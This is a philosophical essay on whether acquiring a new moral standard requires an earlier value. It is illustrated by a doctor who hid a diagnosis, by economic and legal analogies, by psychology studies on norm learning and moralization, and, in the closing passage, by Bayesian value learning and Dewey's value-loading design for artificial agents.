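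This reply relies on what the doctor owed her patient, so it would not satisfy someone who thinks that all standards depend on what a person already values. Williams would say that the patient's blame rested on the useful fiction that the doctor had a reason not to lie. Bagley thinks that if the doctor's values were unsettled, it may have been an open question whether she had such a reason, and her response to the blame helped to settle it. Later events often affect how we can truly describe earlier ones, so this is less odd than it sounds. For example, whether a conversation on a train was the beginning of a marriage depends on what the two people do afterwards. Bagley's answer still doesn't help if the doctor's values firmly favoured sparing patients. In that case, the patient must appeal to what she owed him or accept that he was relying on a fiction.

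### Compliance and commitment

Another objection is that criticism can change people's behaviour without giving them a commitment. Bagley notes that people tend to feel insulted by the apology "if I knew it bothered you so much, I wouldn't have done it", which ignores their reasons for being bothered. Margaret tells Henry not to repent, because she wants him to see that he has been unfair and inhumane, and his repentance would be worthless to her if he gave in only to have peace at home.

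Bagley argues that the mechanism Williams describes can produce only this shallow kind of change. He compares it with a scene in the film *The Big Lebowski* in which Walter Sobchak smashes up a car to teach a boy not to steal from him. If the boy fears Walter, he has a reason not to steal from him again, just as a pupil who admires the school's star quarterback and wants his esteem has a reason to avoid his disapproval. But neither needs to think that Walter's or the quarterback's demands are justified.

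Tsai accepts that a person who changes to keep someone's respect doesn't yet care about the matter for the right reason. He calls this "a moral second-best", but thinks it can lead to something better. A child may start sharing toys only to avoid a time-out and later come to share because it is fair. Similarly, a doctor who begins telling patients the truth to avoid reproach may come to see why it matters to them. This plausibly describes how some people learn. It shows that compliance can come before commitment, but it doesn't explain how one leads to the other, and some children share only while a parent is watching.

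Bagley offers a more promising starting point, a distinction he takes from Williams between wanting to meet other people's expectations and wanting to live with them by standards that both sides accept. The doctor could meet the patient's expectations simply by doing as he asked. To live with him by shared standards, she would have to find out why he thought the decision was his and whether she could agree. Wanting shared standards may well explain why she kept thinking about his complaint after her first reaction. But that wish was not itself a standard about patients' decisions, because she could have thought the matter over just as sincerely and concluded that he was wrong.

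### Making the standard her own

To make the standard her own, the doctor has to separate the patient's complaint from his anger, which she can do by asking whether she would have done anything wrong if he had never found out. If she thinks the only harm was that he was upset, she has not yet understood him. If she thinks the decision was his whether or not he found out, she has to admit that telling the ulcer story was wrong and did not merely turn out badly. She can apologise for taking the decision from him and still truthfully say that she meant to be kind.

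She then has to apply the standard when nobody is likely to blame her. Some of her patients will never suspect she is hiding anything, and others will say they would rather not know. The patient who confronted her wanted to be told, so doing what would have satisfied him won't always be right. If she understands his complaint, she will ask other patients how much they want to hear and respect their answers. She must also be able to defend this practice to colleagues who think it is cruel, and to change it if they show her she has misjudged what patients can decide.

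The doctor also has to be able to hold to the standard against the man who taught it to her. Suppose his wife falls ill a year later, and he asks the doctor to tell her it is only an ulcer. If the doctor mainly wants his respect, she has a strong reason to agree. If she is committed to the standard, she will tell him that his wife should decide how much she wants to know, even if he leaves angrier than he was the first time.

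## When a new standard counts as an instance of an old value

A value as broad as caring about people covers almost any standard a decent person might adopt, and the wish to do right, whatever that turns out to be, covers every moral standard. The doctor always cared about people, and her new standard of letting them make their own decisions is an instance of that value, since letting people decide is one way of caring about them. So is sparing them bad news, and the recruit at the sanatorium also cared about people when she stopped comforting them.

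Someone who rejects the prior-value claim can win just as easily by describing the old value narrowly. Suppose we say that the doctor valued giving patients in pain morphine every six hours. If she reads that every four hours works better and changes the schedule, she counts as having a new value under this description, though her outlook hasn't changed. Under a more reasonable description, such as "relieving fear and pain on the ward", her respect for patients' decisions still counts as new.

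We can't choose between the sensible descriptions by asking which is true. The doctor did care about people, and she did so mainly by relieving their fear and pain. *Autodetermination in Microeconomics* (2004) quotes the philosopher Alexander Rosenberg on a similar danger in economics, the "Scylla and Charybdis of falsity or tautology". The prior-value claim is false if we describe values narrowly, and if we describe them broadly enough to make it true of everybody, it no longer helps to explain why the doctor changed when most of her colleagues in 1960 didn't.

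### Tastes like the Rocky Mountains

The boldest use of broad description is in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, by the Chicago economists Stigler and Becker (1977). The title is the Latin maxim that there is no disputing about tastes. Stigler and Becker suggest that this is because tastes, like the Rocky Mountains, will still be there next year and are the same for everyone, whereas people usually take the maxim as advice to stop arguing once a disagreement comes down to taste. *De Gustibus* proposes to explain all widespread or lasting behaviour by differences in prices and incomes, without assuming that tastes have changed.

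This looks hopeless for music. The economist Alfred Marshall had observed that the more good music a man hears, the stronger his taste for it is likely to become. Stigler and Becker reply that the listener doesn't want concerts as such. He wants something he produces from them, which they call music appreciation. In simplified form:

*M = f(t, S)*

Here *M* is the appreciation he produces, *t* is the time he spends listening, and *S* is the skill he has built up from earlier listening and from education. An experienced listener produces more appreciation in an hour than a novice does, so he needs less time for the same amount. He therefore consumes more of it, as he might buy more apples if their price fell, while his taste for it stays the same.

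Heroin has the opposite effect. Each use reduces the addict's capacity to get euphoria from the drug, so the same euphoria takes more heroin and costs more. If he is determined to have it at almost any price, he takes more and more heroin and gets less and less euphoria, though his tastes again stay the same.

Stigler and Becker treat custom similarly. Older people have spent years acquiring skills suited to the world they grew up in, and have little time left to profit from new ones. By this reasoning, an older doctor who went on telling ulcer stories in 1975 may have wanted the same thing as her younger colleagues, but had learned to reassure people while they had learned to break bad news. The doctor in the example could also have had one unchanging taste, for well-cared-for patients. The confrontation would then have made honest care easier for her to produce, by teaching her how such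 a conversation might go, and so she switched.

Stigler and Becker admit that they can't prove their thesis directly and that anyone could quickly name things it doesn't yet explain. They defend it as the more productive assumption, because economists who can explain anything by saying "tastes changed" have no reason to look for the cost or skill that made the difference. They call their hypothesis trivial, because it only means applying the usual economic logic as widely as possible, but also demanding, because economists who accept it may not hand the hard cases to psychologists.

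Critics have replied that this approach only lets the modeller make arbitrary assumptions about *S* instead of about preferences. Jacobs (2016), in *Accounting for Changing Tastes*, quotes Cowen's remark that saying music becomes better at producing relaxation is not radically different from saying that the taste for music changes. He also quotes Sobel's point that the modeller can choose how much skill people have, how it works and what they ultimately want. Nobody can observe *S* directly, so the modeller can always assume whatever amount fits the behaviour. Jacobs concludes that the approach is practically irrefutable and therefore no better than saying that preferences change arbitrarily.

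The theory seems to make some predictions, such as that a tax should reduce the use of harmfully addictive goods only a little and of beneficially addictive goods a lot. But Stigler and Becker also suggest using people's sensitivity to price to find out which addictions are harmful. If an economist sorts addictions this way, the prediction can't fail, so it tests the theory only if she has some other way of sorting them first.

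Other critics objected that many addicts are miserable and check themselves into clinics, which suggests they haven't been getting what they wanted. According to Jacobs, Becker answered that they may have taken a reasonable gamble, not knowing how strongly the drug would hook them, and lost. That is probably true of some addicts, but it also shows how easily the theory can accommodate evidence that seemed to count against it.

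However, Jacobs thinks that whether preferences are stable is strictly speaking a matter of definition, because we can describe any change in behaviour as either a change in preferences or a change in some further factor on which fixed preferences depend. So a philosopher who says only that the doctor acquired a new value has explained no more than an economist who says that her skills improved.

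Even if the approach is good economics, it gives the prior-value claim little support. A boy who has never heard a symphony has a taste for music appreciation only in the sense that an economist includes *M* in the formula for the boy's wants. He doesn't care about it or use it in judging what to do, so he doesn't yet value it. The approach also has trouble explaining the doctor's judgment of her past. If her tastes never changed, the ulcer story was the best care she could produce with the skills she had. She might regret not having had better skills, as a pianist regrets having started late, but she would have no reason to reproach herself.

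Some theorists of choice allow for deeper changes. Dietrich and List (2011), in *A model of non-informational preference change*, complain that standard models contain "no such thing as genuine preference change", only people with fixed fundamental preferences who learn new facts. In their own model, each option has many dimensions, and only some of them affect what a person prefers. This fits the case of the doctor, who knew all along that she had made the decision for her patient and only later began to count it. Bradley (2009), in *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change*, compares models that hold a person's basic desires fixed with a more general one in which they can change. We can therefore describe a new value precisely, but that doesn't tell us whether the doctor had one.

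### Judges who extend a precedent

Judges also have to show that new decisions follow from old ones. In 1852 New York's highest court ruled that a dealer who had labelled a jar of poisonous belladonna as dandelion extract must compensate the woman who took it, though he had sold it to a druggist, not to her. In 1916 the same court heard the case of a man who was thrown from his Buick when a defective wooden wheel collapsed. He had bought the car from a dealer, so he had no contract with Buick. Judge Benjamin Cardozo ruled in his favour, arguing that the principle of the poison case was never limited to poisons but applied to anything that would endanger people if made carelessly.

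An 1873 ruling had protected the makers of a boiler that exploded, and Cardozo had to explain why it didn't count against his position. The chief judge dissented, reading the older cases as covering only things that are dangerous in themselves, like poison.

Robert Brandom uses judges as a model of how any concept gets its content. In *A Spirit of Trust* (2019), his book on Hegel, he imagines judges who have no statutes and can justify a decision only by citing earlier ones. When no earlier decision settles a case, the judge selects the precedents that seem most important to her and treats others as mistaken or irrelevant. She then states a principle that the selected precedents illustrate, and presents it as what her predecessors had been applying all along without managing to say it clearly. Later judges treat her decision in the same way, and it becomes a mistake unless they build on it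 and so make it part of the law's development.

Brandom thinks such a judge both finds an earlier commitment and makes one. If we look forward from the day before the decision, she makes the law more definite than it was, but if we look back from a later point at which her account has held up, she found out what the earlier judges had committed themselves to. He thinks we seem to have to choose between the two only because people assume that a concept must have its full content before anyone applies it.

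The doctor can treat her own past this way. She remembers her anger at her father, her hopes for her sister and her annoyance at the dean, and she sets aside years of ulcer stories as mistakes. She concludes that she always believed people should run their own lives. This may be a sincere and sensible reading of her life. But if she had dismissed the patient's complaint, she could have remembered the wives who thanked her and the nights she sat up with frightened men, and concluded just as sensibly that she had always put her patients' peace of mind first.

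Brandom's account therefore doesn't support the prior-value claim. Defenders of that claim want the old value to explain why the doctor accepted the complaint. If her commitments in 1960 depend partly on how she later came to read her past, they can't explain why she came to read it that way. Her story about herself is evidence of an earlier value only where we can check it against something she thought or did before the patient complained.

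She is also less constrained than a judge. Judges publish their reasons, lawyers for the losing side point out precedents that don't fit, and higher courts can overrule them, all under rules the judges didn't write for the case at hand. The doctor selects her own precedents from memory, and nobody has the job of reminding her of the times she was happy to manage other people's lives. Friends who knew her in 1960 could remind her of some of them, if she asked.

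The comparison helps the doctor in another respect. The court held Buick liable for a car sold years before the ruling, judging that sale by a principle the court was only then stating in full. She can likewise judge the ulcer story by a standard she reached afterwards.

### Deriving the standard from the value as she held it

To keep the argument from depending on word choice, we can first settle on a description of the old value and then ask three questions. Could the doctor have derived her new standard from the old value as she held it at the time? Could someone with the same old value have rejected the standard without being inconsistent? Would she still hold the standard if she gave up the old value?

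The *derivation test* needs two restrictions. First, we describe the value "as she then held it", that is, by what she counted for and against an act at the time, not by the best later interpretation of it. Second, she may add only factual premises. If she could add "letting patients decide is part of what caring requires", she could derive the standard from caring, but she would be assuming what we wanted to explain.

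In 1960 the doctor judged her care of patients by their fear, pain and hope. From that standard and the facts about how informed patients fare, she could at most derive the rule that she should inform patients when it does them good. Her patient taught her a different standard, respect for his decisions, which therefore fails the derivation test if the old value is her care for patients.

The result is less clear if we start from her anger at her father. At eighteen, she may have believed only that parents shouldn't choose their daughters' careers, which implies nothing about cancer patients. Or she may have believed that nobody should make another adult's decisions for them. In that case, to fault her own conduct she needed only the fact that she had done this to her patient. She knew that fact but overlooked its implication for years, as people do. Her anger fits both descriptions, much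 as your earlier sums fit both plus and quus.

We would need evidence from before the confrontation, such as whether she had ever objected when somebody steered a stranger for the stranger's own good and she had nothing at stake. A letter from 1955 in which she defended a patient's right to refuse an operation would nearly settle the matter in favour of the prior-value claim, and of Sinhababu's view that she had the aversion all along. If such cases hadn't bothered her, that would favour the view, held by philosophers such as McDowell, that she learned something her old outlook didn't contain.

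### A colleague who says no

To apply the *rejection test*, we can imagine a colleague who cares about patients' fear and pain exactly as the doctor did, knows the same facts and hears the same complaint. He thinks it over and keeps telling ulcer stories. We may think him wrong, but he hasn't contradicted himself, because the stories still serve what he cares about. If he had also argued for years that no adult may decide for another, he would be inconsistent.

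The rejection test and the derivation test give the same result if derivation means deduction. If the doctor could deduce the new standard from her old value and the facts, anyone who accepted both but rejected the standard would contradict himself. But many philosophers don't think good practical reasoning has to be deductive, and if we count non-deductive reasoning as derivation, the tests can disagree. On Williams's and Richardson's accounts, for example, the doctor could reason soundly from caring to informing, while her colleague reasoned just as soundly from caring to sparing. Her standard would then pass the derivation test, but her colleague could reject it without inconsistency.

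A defender can reply that a value needn't require everything that counts as an instance of it. Chess is an instance of a game, but a man who likes games can dislike chess without contradicting himself. Likewise, informing could be an instance of caring although caring doesn't demand it. This is a fair point about the word "instance", but liking games doesn't by itself explain why someone took up chess, since people who took up bridge like games too. The rejection test is useful because it shows when an old value similarly fails to explain by itself why the doctor adopted a new standard. This fits Bagley's view that the patient's blame is part of the explanation.

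The two tests give opposite results for Korsgaard's argument. If the argument works, the colleague contradicts himself by lying to his patients, however carefully he has thought about it. By the rejection test, the new standard therefore follows from something the doctor was already committed to. By the derivation test it is still new, because being committed to a value in this way is not yet holding it.

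### Giving the old value up

The *survival test* draws on a point the American psychologist Gordon Allport made against theories that trace every adult motive to a few basic instincts. *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (Allport, 1937) describes a musician who first mastered his instrument because someone had sneered at his playing. Years later nobody could sneer at him, and he loves the instrument more than anything else. It also describes a sailor who went to sea to earn a living and still longs for the sea after becoming a rich banker. In each case, the first motive gave rise to a second and then disappeared. Allport says the remaining bond between the two is "historical, not functional", like the bond between a tree and the seed it grew from.

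If Allport describes the musician correctly, the man is a counterexample to the prior-value claim. His love of the instrument isn't an instance of his wish to silence a critic, since a competent player who hated practising would have silenced the critic just as well. A defender of the claim could say that the musician must always have had some broader desire, perhaps for mastery. Allport answers replies of this kind by noting that psychologists who explain people by their basic instincts produce very different lists of them, and he calls the theory that everyone is fundamentally selfish either superficial or "a useless redundancy".

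The British psychologist William McDougall had raised a better objection. If practice can turn a means into a motive, people who dress every day should develop an overwhelming desire to get dressed. Allport answers that a skill motivates people only while they are still mastering it. New drivers are keen to drive, for example, but with experience they drive only to get somewhere. Art, science and love motivate people for life because nobody fully masters them. Respect for patients' decisions may also keep motivating a doctor, since each patient wants to know a different amount. We wouldn't expect her to become devoted to the hospital's disclosure form, because she can master it in a week.

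To apply the survival test to the doctor, suppose that twenty years on the ward have worn her out. She no longer minds much whether patients are comfortable, and she moves to a laboratory where she rarely meets any. A man telephones for his result, and a clerk wants to put him off by saying it isn't ready. If the doctor still thinks the man is entitled to know, and would feel at fault if she let the clerk do this, her standard has outlasted her concern for patients' comfort. The test gives a different result for the colleague who began telling patients after a ruinous lawsuit, because he would probably stop if a new law protected him from being sued.

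But survival alone doesn't make something a value. Allport's evidence includes phobias, nervous tics and an experiment in which Olson applied collodion, a solution that dries to a film, to rats' ears. The rats tried to clean it off. A month after the experiment began, their ears showed no trace of irritation under a microscope, but they were still making far more cleaning movements than other rats. The doctor's standard has to be more than a habit like this, so it matters that she would feel at fault.

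The survival test favours Callard and Tsai, who both think a person can begin with one motive and end with a value that no longer depends on it. It doesn't favour any view about how the change happened, because it concerns only what supports the standard now.

### Where the tests disagree

The survival test and the derivation test can conflict in two ways. A woman who loves opera in general may discover *The Marriage of Figaro* through that love, later lose interest in opera, and still love *Figaro*. Her love of *Figaro* was an instance of an old value, but it outlasted that value. A standard can also collapse along with a value that nobody could have derived it from. The doctor may have kept to her new practice only because she wanted this patient's respect. If she stopped wanting it and went back to the ulcer story, that would show that the practice had depended on her wish for respect,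 even though that wish could equally have supported the opposite practice.

The prior-value claim is about what a person already held when she changed, and of the three tests, the derivation test comes closest to addressing that. The rejection test is a good check on the derivation test because it exposes old values that we have described too broadly to explain anything. The survival test is more useful for finding out whether a standard has become the person's own.

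If the old value is the doctor's care for her patients' comfort, her standard was new by all three tests. She couldn't have derived it from that care, her colleague could reject it without inconsistency, and it could outlast the care. If the old value is her objection to being steered, the answer depends on whom that objection already covered in 1960. She may have minded when anyone was steered, or only when she or a few people she loved were.

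## What psychology shows about acquiring norms

Before the confrontation, nobody asked the doctor whether she minded seeing strangers steered. Psychologists can question people before and after a lesson or rebuke, so they have a better chance of telling a new standard from an old one that had gone unnoticed. They can also study small children, who have had less time to acquire values that a new norm could fall under.

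### Norms that children infer from a single act

In *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm*, Schmidt, Butler and colleagues (2016) tested 48 three-year-olds from German daycare centres. An adult rummaged in her bag, pulled out an object and something to use as a tool, laughed in surprise, and did something pointless with them, such as pushing the object forward with the flat end of a piece of wood. After the child took a turn, a hand puppet that had been asleep came back and moved the object differently, laying the wood on top of it and pushing. The researchers counted how often the child protested in four such tasks.

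For some children, the adult caught their eye and said "Look!" before she acted. A second group watched a stranger at a nearby table, who ignored them, do the same thing deliberately. A third group saw the stranger do it by accident and say "Oops!" Objections averaged 1.56, 1.13 and 0.38 out of a possible four, respectively. A second experiment, with 48 other children, removed any hint that there was a right way to do it. The objects were now junk, such as a damaged snail shell, which an adult pretended to find on the child's chair and threw into a trash bag. The averages fell to 0.94, 0.81 and 0.19, but the pattern was the same.

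All the children had practised correcting the puppet beforehand, so a habit of correcting it can't explain why they objected less after an accident. The puppet also moved the object successfully, so they weren't pointing out a failure. Schmidt and colleagues conclude that three-year-olds readily take one deliberate act to show how everybody ought to do it. *Young children attribute normativity to novel actions without pedagogy or normative language* (Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello, 2011) reports an earlier experiment that supports the same conclusion.

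The children did not already care how people push snail shells when they came to daycare, but a defender of the prior-value claim can answer that they already wanted to do things as their group does them. This answer gets some support from *The emergence of human prosociality*, a 2014 review, according to which someone who enforces a convention that doesn't affect her shows that she cares about the group's ways for their own sake. A child with that value could derive the norm if she also believed that people here push shells with the flat end, but she had seen only one stranger do it, once. Her objection to the puppet's way fits two explanations. She may have formed a false belief about local custom and applied a value she already held, or she may simply have found the puppet's way wrong, as Ginsborg's child finds "43" wrong.

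The children also objected fairly rarely, which Schmidt and colleagues think may be due to shyness. Their count included children who told an adult "He does it differently!", which a child can say without thinking that the puppet did anything wrong. More importantly for the doctor's case, the children were judging a puppet and not themselves. Schroeder, Darling and Blake (2025) come closer to the doctor's case in *Children adjust behavior in novel social environment to reflect local prosocial norms*. They studied whether children change their own conduct after a brief exposure to how people behave in a new place. But a child can adapt to local habits without feeling at fault for what she did before.

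By the age of three, children have also had years of adults telling them what to do. *Preverbal infants' understanding of social norms* (2024) notes that most accounts date an understanding of norms to the third year, and considers whether it starts earlier. Even if it does, an infant's readiness to pick up norms, like Ginsborg's sense of fit, would not yet be a value.

### Two ways for an activity to become a moral matter

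The American psychologist Paul Rozin studied how adults come to see as right or wrong something they used to regard as neither. He called this *moralization*. Rozin (1997) gives the examples of slavery and, more recently, cigarette smoking, which Americans had treated as a personal preference.

Rozin distinguished two ways people come to see something as a moral matter. In *moral expansion*, according to Mental Health at Home's *What is moralization* (2021), new learning or experience leads someone to form a brand new moral belief. In *moral piggybacking*, they connect something they had thought neutral with a moral principle they already hold. The claim that a new standard must come from a value one already held implies that every case is piggybacking, so a clear case of expansion would be a counterexample.

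Moral objections to smoking seem to be an example of piggybacking, in which a new standard comes from a value people already hold. The debate about passive smoking persuaded people that smokers harm others, and almost everyone already thought that harming others was wrong. But when Rozin and Singh surveyed Americans in 1999, disgust at smoking was a better predictor of whether people called it immoral than the belief that it causes harm. Perhaps disgust had given some of them a new standard, but they may equally have become disgusted after deciding that smoking was wrong. A survey taken at one time can't show which came first.

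In *Moralization and Becoming a Vegetarian* (1997), Rozin, Markwith and Stoess compared people who gave up meat for moral reasons with people who gave it up for their health. The moral vegetarians felt more disgust at the thought of eating meat. According to Faunalytics' *Moralization And Becoming A Vegetarian*, those who had started for moral reasons also rejected a wider range of animal products and gave more reasons for their present diet. If people collect reasons for a standard after they adopt it, the reasons they give years later are weak evidence of how they acquired it. A vegetarian who now cites cruelty, waste and her health may have started with only one of these, or with a reaction to a slaughterhouse visit that she couldn't at first explain.

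### Learning to object to meat

Feinberg, Kovacheff and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Process of Moralization*, tried to observe people's moral views as they changed. In their first study, they followed students in Toronto through a compulsory psychology course whose professor often talked about the suffering of animals. Of the 135 students who answered all three questionnaires, 48 came to see eating meat as more of a moral matter, 40 already saw it that way and 47 barely changed.

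In the second study, 239 American meat-eaters watched videos about animal suffering over about a month. Fifty-seven moralized eating meat, 46 did not change, and 136 moved slightly the other way. The third study showed the same videos to 350 people who ate meat often and had said at the start that eating it was "not at all" immoral. Even so, 46 of them moralized it. More people moved the other way than moralized, but it is unclear how many, because the group sizes printed in the paper add up to only 288.

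The 46 people in the third study resemble the doctor, since nothing in their first answers suggested that they held the standard. The best predictors of who would moralize were piggybacking and the strength of emotions such as guilt, disgust and outrage at the thought of eating meat. Once Feinberg and colleagues took both into account, people's beliefs about how much animals suffer and their sympathy for the animals did not improve the prediction. The people most likely to moralize already gave weight to harm and care when judging right and wrong, or saw being moral as central to who they were. One extra point on a five-point scale of how central being moral was to them nearly tripled the odds.

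This is only weak evidence for the prior-value claim because of how the researchers measured piggybacking. They asked the students how far the professor's remarks led them to think about "your own personal morality and the values you hold", and about moral values in general. A student who was forming a new value could truthfully answer "very much". The answers also don't show which old principle a student had in mind, or whether that principle already covered animals. The measure of moralization has the opposite bias. The researchers asked how far a person's position on meat reflected her "core moral beliefs and convictions", so a newly acquired conviction that was separate from her others might score low. These studies could hardly have found moral expansion, because none of the questions was designed to detect it.

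Emotion and piggybacking each predicted moralization when the researchers held the other constant, and they conclude that either one alone can lead people to moralize something. If someone can moralize meat through emotion without connecting it to any principle she held, that would be expansion. But guilt and outrage already involve seeing something as wrong, so a person who feels guilty about her dinner may have adopted the standard first. She may also have held a principle that the questionnaire missed. People are often bad at saying what they value, and a survey could easily miss an aversion that, as Sinhababu describes, causes little feeling until something provokes it.

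An experiment by Wisneski and Skitka (2017) gives better evidence that emotion can be a cause. People who saw disgusting pictures connected with abortion came to see abortion as more of a moral issue, but people who saw unrelated disgusting pictures did not, so disgust alone was not enough. Other psychologists had claimed that disgust from an unrelated source, such as a bad smell, makes people judge more harshly. In a 2015 meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies), Landy and Goodwin found that this effect was very small at most, and that it might disappear after correcting for unpublished studies that found no effect.

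Feinberg and colleagues had no comparison group that watched other videos, so some people may have changed because the researchers kept asking them about meat. They also report that people came to see eating meat as a moral issue gradually, at a roughly constant rate, which seems to count against sudden conversion. But they fitted this trend to the whole group, and a group's average can rise smoothly even if each person changes abruptly, as long as they change at different times.

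### Criticism for a prejudiced remark

The meat-eaters watched videos and were not personally accused of anything. Social psychologists have also studied, mostly in experiments on prejudice, what happens when one person tells another that she has done something wrong.

In a set of experiments, Czopp, Monteith and Mark (2006) showed White participants photographs with short descriptions and asked them to guess something about each person. "This person can be found behind bars", next to a photograph of a Black man, could describe a criminal or a bartender. Some participants then received a typed message objecting that they had given stereotyped answers about Black people. On a second set of photographs, they gave fewer stereotyped answers than participants who had received no objection. They also felt bad about themselves and reported less prejudiced attitudes. Neither the critic's race (Black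 or White) nor the hostility of the message made a clear difference to their later answers.

*Does Confronting Prejudice Reduce Intergroup Bias?* (Wood, Persson and colleagues, 2025) pooled 91 results from experiments of this kind. Simply Psychology's article of the same name counts 32 experiments in 19 publications. On average, criticism reduced bias by about half a standard deviation, and there was little sign that researchers had withheld unfavourable results. The effect was largest on the use of stereotypes and smaller on behaviour and intentions. Criticism had no significant effect on the prejudiced beliefs people reported.

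Monteith and her colleagues' explanation of the effect fits the prior-value claim. In their account, a critic makes someone notice a gap between her behavior and a standard, she feels guilty and broods on it, and next time she stops herself. This should work only if she accepts the criticism as valid. The standard can be her own or one she knows other people hold. An earlier study by Zuwerink and colleagues (1996) supports the part about her own standards. Among people low in prejudice, those who fell further short of their own standards for treating Black people felt guiltier. People high in prejudice did not show this pattern.

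Kroeper's dissertation, *Expecting Prejudice Confrontation to Backfire*, says that experiments consistently find that criticism affects even highly prejudiced people who reject egalitarian values. It should have little effect on them if it worked only through standards people already held. But Kroeper adds that researchers had tested this only where egalitarian norms are strong. These participants may therefore have given way to a norm they knew about without accepting it, like the doctor's colleague who told patients the truth after a lawsuit. The lack of an effect on beliefs fits this reading.

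The evidence for it is mixed, however. Wood and colleagues note that criticism stressing social norms seems no more effective than criticism that doesn't, and that people who worry more about what others think of their prejudices don't respond more strongly. They also had too few studies to test Monteith's explanation directly. People don't need to have endorsed equality before a critic can change how they act, but it's much less clear whether the critic can also get them to endorse equality.

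The experiment most like the doctor's case concerns compliments. In *How to Confront a Compliment?*, Burns had people criticised for using stereotypes of women. Those who had used negative stereotypes felt guiltier and showed less bias afterwards than people who received no criticism, but those who had used flattering ones did not. Someone who says that women are naturally caring probably thinks she is being nice, as the doctor did when she told the ulcer story. If she holds no standard against flattering generalisations, the prior-value claim predicts that she will shrug off the criticism, which fits the result. But the doctor also shrugged off her patient's complaint at first. A participant who reports no guilt within the hour might still see the point months later, after someone assumes that she will take the notes at every meeting because she is a woman.

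Researchers usually measured bias right after the criticism, mostly in young White Americans in laboratories or online. The few longer studies suggest that the effect can last for days or weeks. In a field experiment, Munger (2016) rebuked Twitter users for racist insults. Those users posted fewer such insults for some weeks if the critic did not belong to the insulted group, but the effect was gone after two months. If they had made the standard their own, they should not have needed another reminder so soon.

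Criticism of one fault can also affect related behaviour. In research by Chaney and colleagues, people who had been criticised for stereotyping women later used fewer stereotypes about Black people. According to PsyPost's *Confronting a person's use of stereotypes about one group reduces their use*, this was partly because they had spent more time thinking about racial equality. Either the criticism gave them a more general standard than the critic had mentioned, or it reminded them of one they already had. The second seems likelier, since most people at an American university know that stereotyping is supposed to be wrong.

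### Arguments that start from the listener's values

Matthew Feinberg, who led the research on meat, has also studied *moral reframing* with the sociologist Robb Willer. Moral reframing means arguing for a position from the listener's values instead of one's own. In *The Moral Roots of Environmental Attitudes* (2013), they had Americans read different arguments for protecting the environment. One described the harm people were doing to nature. Another emphasized filth and contamination to appeal to conservatives, who tend to care more than liberals about purity. Conservatives who read about contamination supported environmental protection about as much as liberals did.

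Feinberg and Willer found similar effects on other issues in *From Gulf to Bridge* (2015). Conservatives became more supportive of same-sex marriage when the argument presented gay couples as patriotic Americans, and liberals became more supportive of military spending when the argument appealed to fairness. Voelkel, Mernyk and Willer (2023) extended the idea to election campaigns. In two large survey experiments, a candidate with left-wing economic policies won more support by framing them around values such as patriotism and family.

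People therefore seem easier to persuade through what they already care about, but this doesn't show that they can't be persuaded in other ways. Reframing also tends not to pass on the speaker's own standard. A conservative who wants to clean up a forest because the rubbish disgusts him has a new opinion about forests, but he may still not think that polluting them wrongs anyone.

Arguments can change conduct as well as opinions. *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2020) reports an experiment in which 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes were assigned to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Each student read an article and joined a fifty-minute discussion, and could also watch a short video. Afterwards, 43 percent of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29 percent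 of the charity group. The researchers also had campus food receipts for 495 of the students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, the share that included meat fell from 52 to 45 percent in the meat group and stayed at 52 percent in the charity group.

*Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2021) reports a follow-up by the same researchers with 730 students. All of them read and discussed the argument, but only half saw a film with footage of factory farms. The share who thought eating factory-farmed meat unethical rose from 37 to 54 percent, and the film made no detectable difference to this increase. Meat purchases fell again. So a vivid shock may matter less than Feinberg's research with videos suggests, at least for students who have just spent an hour discussing the question.

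These students read an essay by the philosopher James Rachels, who starts from the principle that it is wrong to cause pain without a good enough reason. He expects readers to accept this already, and argues that factory farming violates it. Those who came to agree with him may well have applied to meat a value they had held since childhood. But any argument has to start from something its readers accept, so when experiments use arguments to change people's minds, the changes will begin from an old value or belief, no matter how often people acquire standards in other ways.

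Researchers could study cases like the doctor's by asking people about dozens of situations in which one adult steers another for her own good, with nothing at stake for the person answering. Months later, some of these people would hear a complaint like the patient's about something they had done themselves, and others would hear only that their deception had made somebody unhappy. If people who had never objected to steering came to condemn their own conduct on the patient's grounds, and still did so a year later, that would be strong evidence against the prior-value claim. The researchers would have to hide the questions about steering among many others, since being asked whether it is all right to manage a stranger's life may lead people to wonder about it before anyone complains.

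## What formal theories of value learning allow

Someone who builds a formal model of a learner decides what it starts with, so they can check whether a standard it adopts later was there from the start. Experimenters studying people have to guess what those people valued before anyone criticised them. Computer scientists use *value learning* to mean the process by which a person or a machine comes to hold or represent values from experience or feedback. Callard uses the phrase more narrowly, for an aspirant's own efforts to learn values.

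### Criticism as evidence

In the simplest model, an agent is unsure which of several *value functions* is right. A value function, also called a utility function, scores outcomes as better or worse. Suppose the doctor thinks either comfort or honesty is what matters in treating the dying, and gives comfort a probability of 0.7 and honesty 0.3. She also assumes that patients have some insight into what doctors owe them. She therefore thinks a patient she had comforted with a lie would complain with probability 0.2 if comfort is what matters, and 0.6 if honesty is.

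When the patient complains, she applies Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities. She multiplies each starting probability by the probability of the complaint and divides by the total:

*P(honesty, given the complaint) = (0.3 × 0.6) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 0.18 / 0.32 ≈ 0.56*

Comfort falls to about 0.44. A second complaint of the same kind would raise honesty to about 0.79.

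She decides what to do by taking a weighted average of each option's scores. Suppose hiding a diagnosis scores 10 for comfort and 0 for honesty, while telling the patient scores 4 for comfort and 10 for honesty. Before the complaint, hiding averages 7 and telling 5.8, so she hides the diagnosis. Afterwards, hiding averages about 4.4 and telling about 7.4, so she tells the patient.

Daniel Dewey proposed a design like this for artificial agents in 2011. According to *Value learning*, an article on the forum LessWrong, he worried that an agent built simply to maximise rewards could end up pursuing something other than what people value. The rule that Dewey describes in *Value loading* gives each action *a* the following score:

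*score(a) = Σ p(w | e, a) × Σ p(C(u) | w) × u(w)*

The first sum runs over the possible worlds *w*, each weighted by its probability given the evidence *e* and the action. The second runs over the candidate functions *u*, each weighted by the probability that it is correct in that world. In Dewey's simplest example, the agent trusts its programmers completely, so when they say that cake is better than death, that settles which function is correct.

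### A value that is missing from the list

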